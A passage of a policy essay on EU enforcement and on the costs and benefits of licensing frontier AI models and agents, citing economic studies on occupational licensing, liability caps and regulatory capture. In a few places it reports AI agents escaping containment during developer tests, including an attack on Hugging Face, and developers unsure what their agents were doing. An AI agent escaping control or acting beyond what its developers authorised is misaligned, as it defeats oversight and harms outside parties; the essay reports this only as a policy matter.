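So far the Commission has only requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

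The summer's failed containment was a harder case for the Commission. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent more questions about how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

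OpenAI and Anthropic's replies to the European Commission's requests for information arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but its spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

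The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official said that the rules do not apply during the test, but do apply if the model escapes and affects the European market, as he said happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If they are right, Europe's power over market access would do little about accidents inside a developer's laboratory. If the official is right, the Commission can punish a containment failure, but it can't require a developer to have its barriers inspected before the test begins.

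The Commission also has little direct power over what customers connect to a model. The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and the systems those developers build on their own models. If the bicycle wholesaler were in Europe and had built its agent on another company's model, national authorities would generally be responsible for the agent. The Commission could make the developer withdraw the model, which would stop the agent and every other product built on that model, but it would have no equally direct way to cut off the agent's telephone line.

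## Who would gain and who would lose from licensing?

If a regulator made a developer withdraw a model, the developer would lose sales, and the bicycle wholesaler and thousands of other customers would lose their agents. Licensing would also shift costs and advantages between companies. Critics have argued since 2023 that the market leaders would benefit most.

Opponents of licensing usually combine three claims, any of which could be true without the others: a licence costs a small firm about as much as a large one, licensed firms come to influence the regulator, and limits on access give too much power to the people who still have access.

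### Fixed costs

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues against licensing AI by drawing on the history of radio. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), he writes that broadcast licences were originally meant to prevent interference and encourage a diversity of voices, but that the industry gradually got the conditions weakened and the licences came to protect their holders' businesses.

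Some of this harm is specific to radio, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town and the FCC has to turn someone away. An AI licence could work more like a driving licence, which anyone who passes the test can have. Wheeler agrees that AI models aren't scarce like the airwaves, but he thinks the lack of scarcity would make "pirate AI" easy to set up. Under him, the FCC once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

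Even a licence open to everyone would burden small developers more, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the developer's size. A $10 million review would cost 0.05% of a year's sales for a developer that sells $20 billion, and half of a year's sales for a start-up that sells $20 million. But for a company that spends $1 billion on training, the training is a much larger barrier than the review, which adds only 1% to the cost. The review matters far more for models that are cheap to train. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that a developer could train a model like Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, for less than $1 million, so a $10 million review would cost over ten times as much as the training.

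Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about the effects on everyone else if only a few companies can build leading models. A security flaw or an ordinary mistake in one model would affect every app that uses it. Suppose ten employers screen job applications with software that wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. The chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 10 million if the programs make independent mistakes, but 20% if they all use the same model and it always makes the same mistake.

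They also argue that governments couldn't enforce such a licence, which seems to conflict with the claim that it would protect incumbents. Both claims can be partly true, because a law-abiding start-up would pay for the licence and a criminal would not. But the easier a licence is to ignore, the less it protects large companies.

### What licensing has done in other fields

American states differ in which occupations they license, so economists can compare the same job in different states. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated that licensing an occupation raised its wages by about 15% and reduced its employment by about 29%. Customers valued licensed workers more, which made up for about 80% of the higher prices. Together, workers and customers still lost about 12% of the total benefit they got from the occupation.

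Other studies found no sign that stricter licensing improved quality. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared state rules on how much nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) may do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16% but had no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues) studied a website where people hire tradesmen for home repairs. Where licensing was stricter, customers had fewer tradesmen to choose from and paid more, but were no more satisfied. However, customer reviews can't reflect dangers that emerge much later, such as wiring that starts a fire after several years.

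Licensing can save lives if the work is dangerous and existing standards are low. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. They estimated that requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by about 7%.

These studies are useful evidence about prices and entry, but they can't show how well a licence prevents rare disasters, and preventing those is the main reason for licensing the most capable AI models.

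Product approval is closer to a licence for a model. Stern (2017), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied high-risk medical devices, which manufacturers can't sell until the FDA approves them. The first device of a new type took 34% (7.2 months) longer to get approved than later ones. Small firms were less likely to be first, perhaps because they were less able to afford the wait. Technical novelty explained little of the delay, but approval became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines.

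An AI regulator could therefore help small developers by publishing its tests in advance, although Hassabis wants some of them kept secret. The results for medical devices also suggest that approval rules might hurt a large developer if it was usually first with a new kind of system and its rivals then faced an easier review.

Clear guidelines would be harder to write for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that simple FDA-style approval suits frontier models badly, partly because the product is hard to define. Many of the risks are also so uncertain that regulators can't assign probabilities to them.

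### Who influences the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Kapoor and Narayanan expect licensing to give AI companies more influence over policy, because the companies could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard warns that a licensing board with the final say over who may build the best models might become the most powerful group in the world.

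Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a related objection in April 2026 in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that a single licensing body could hardly deal with every risk of such a general technology, and that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. He calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power". He instead favours transparency rules, government tests for national security risks, and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that would verify developers' claims.

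North Carolina's dental board shows how licence holders can use a regulator against competitors. Six of its eight members were practising dentists. When shops and salons began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that federal competition law applied to the board, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it.

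Leading AI companies have not consistently wanted regulation. Altman asked for licences in 2023 but had changed his position by 2025, and in 2026 Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against even a voluntary 90-day wait. Companies may well like rules that keep out rivals but not ones that delay their own products.

Industry could also capture the alternatives that critics propose. If developers chose and paid the private verifiers Ball proposes, lenient verifiers would get more business. Wheeler wants a new federal agency to set standards for the effects of all AI products, as the FCC limits radio interference from electrical devices, including toys. This would avoid creating a privileged group of licence holders, but companies could still lobby the agency.

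Dividing licensing among existing agencies would give each less power. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a single AI "super-regulator" could overlap or conflict with agencies that already regulate some uses of AI. It favours incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without a drastic increase in staff. Licences for affordances would be easy to divide, with the FCC responsible for calls and the CFTC for currency futures. But the wholesaler might then have to apply to several agencies to run one agent.

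### Who keeps access

Howard's main worry is that a few employees of AI companies could use the full model without safeguards, while customers would get a restricted service. If the model became powerful enough, everyone else would have a strong reason to steal it or bribe someone who had it.

Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde of Anglia Ruskin University make this trade-off central to a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges*, they divide AI governance into four questions and assign each to whoever can enforce an answer. In their framework, developers are responsible for whether people can still control what a system does ("action"), and regulators decide who may use a dangerous capability ("access"). The organisation using the system determines which decisions people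 may hand over to it ("authority"), and governments decide who gets the benefits, burdens and power ("allocation").

Prakash and van der Linde argue that solving one problem can make another worse. Restricting access to a powerful model makes misuse harder but concentrates its power among fewer people. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview away from criminals, but its partners got a security tool that most small firms couldn't use. Their framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions.

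Countries, as well as companies, can lose access. In August 2026 Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey urged Britain to protect itself against a "foreign kill switch" by running frontier AI locally and negotiating guarantees of access with other governments. They also want loss of access listed on national risk registers. The American export controls on Fable 5 suggest the risk is real.

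Licences for affordances, such as internet or trading access, would concentrate power less than limits on who may use the model, because anyone could still use it to write, calculate or look for flaws in their own software. They would mostly determine what an agent is authorised to do without asking anyone, such as placing a hedge.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that this decision belongs to the organisation that authorises the action and "bears the consequences when it goes wrong", rather than to the model's developer. The argument is persuasive for the wholesaler's hedge, because the wholesaler pays for a mistake, but less so for telephone calls, because much of the harm from two hundred unwanted calls falls on the supplier.

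### Why not rely on liability?

Supporters of licensing reply that permission is necessary where nobody could compensate victims afterwards. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that AI firms were taking risks that fall partly on the wider economy and the public.

Liability can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a company with assets A has a probability p of causing harm H, its expected payment is at most p × min(A, H). Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. Its expected payment is at most $20 billion, while the expected damage is $100 billion. After the worst disasters, a company might pay nothing because nobody would be left to sue.

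An opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026 applied this argument to Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. Shareholders can lose no more than they invest. The article argued that the legal justification for this limit rests on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation can deal with the harm a company does, and that only regulation beforehand would work for a catastrophe. It therefore called on Congress to ban share offerings by frontier developers until a new law made them conditional on a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, a public power to pause training, and insurance scaled to plausible harm.

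The article also argued that regulation would become harder the longer it was delayed. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and could not cancel about 80% of it. Once pension funds owned the company's shares, millions of savers would have a reason to oppose a pause. AI companies could then become very hard to regulate, even if there were no licensing board for them to capture.

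Still, a rule on share offerings is an indirect way to make AI safer, because a developer that stayed private could carry on as before until Congress passed a wider licensing law. A ban on offerings might also help Alphabet and Meta, which already have public shareholders and large profits to spend on AI. OpenAI had already postponed its own offering until 2027, with Altman citing safety concerns, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*.

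Common Dreams' article says that licensing made the pharmaceutical, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. The nuclear example is mixed, since American utilities opened only three new reactors between 2000 and 2024, though this was partly because of cheap gas and high building costs. Since 1957, nuclear law has also combined licensing with liability rules that require reactor owners to carry insurance but cap what they must pay after an accident.

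Licensing can weaken liability if companies can use official approval as a defence in court. *Regulating the Innovators*, by the economist Parker Rogers, examines types of medical device for which the FDA had relaxed its rules. More firms entered the market, and deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably increase. For some types they fell, perhaps because manufacturers were more exposed to lawsuits and took more care. An AI licensing law should therefore state that a licence is no defence.

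Courts could also strengthen liability by awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* supports this for catastrophic risks that insurers can't cover. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been much worse, a court could make the developer pay for the risk it had taken. But this would deter developers only if they expected small accidents to come before a disaster.

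The case for requiring permission is strong for models that might cause a catastrophe and weak for a purchasing agent whose mistakes cost thousands of euros.

### Ways to reduce the costs

Several licensing proposals would exempt small companies or make the process easier for them. The size threshold in Anthropic's framework would protect start-ups, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Some companies would try to stay below the threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that unusually many French firms had 49 employees because stricter labour rules begin at 50.

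Automatic approval, as in ControlAI's plan, would remove the wait but not all the paperwork. A regulator could also scale its fees to risk or company size. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The waiver helps, but clinical trials usually cost far more than the fee, and an AI licence with a low fee could likewise require expensive tests.

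Independent board members, whom Hassabis proposes for his standards body, could reduce the risk of capture. They should probably hold a majority, given what happened in North Carolina. The company ethics boards that New York's A3356 requires would raise fixed costs for small firms and do little to keep the regulator independent.

Exemptions and lower fees would do little for people who had lost access to the best models. A regulator could require licensed developers to give outside researchers access. This would fit the view of Kapoor and Narayanan, who want academics, companies and non-profit organisations to develop and evaluate advanced models.

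### Building a model or connecting an agent

Howard opposes licences for building models. However, he would require anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, to disclose the connection, and he wants safety checks and audits before certain connections. He argues that a model can't do harm until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face complicates this argument, because the agents did the damage during a developer's own test.

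A licence for connections would spread the costs differently from a licence for building models:

| | Licence to build or release a model | Licence to connect an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Pays for reviews but may face fewer rivals | Pays little unless it also runs agents |
| New developer | May not be able to afford a review | Can release a model without one |
| Small operator | Pays slightly more and has fewer models to choose from | Pays for its own licence or buys a licensed agent |

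Suppose a model review costs $10 million and the developer passes the whole cost on evenly to its million business customers. A wholesaler among them would pay $10 more. It stands to lose more than that if the regulator suspends the model or if a cheaper rival never enters the market.

A licence for the agent's connections could cost the wholesaler much more. Suppose the application takes 80 hours of staff time at $40 an hour, or $3,200, and an outside audit and a five-member ethics board each cost $10,000 a year. The total for the first year is $23,200. If the agent saves 15 hours of work a week for 50 weeks at $35 an hour, the saving is $26,250, and the licence uses up nearly all of it.

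A large developer could sell the wholesaler a ready-made, licensed agent. If the developer spent $1 million a year on compliance and had 50,000 customers, compliance would cost $20 per customer a year. The wholesaler would probably give up its own agent and buy that one. Requiring every operator to have a licence could therefore protect large companies too, even if anyone could build a model.

The regulator could avoid most of this by making brokers and telephone carriers apply limits to all their customers. With a €60,000 cap on hedges and a limit of five calls a day to any one number, the wholesaler could keep its own agent without applying for anything. Brokers and carriers would have to pay for the software, but many already run similar checks.
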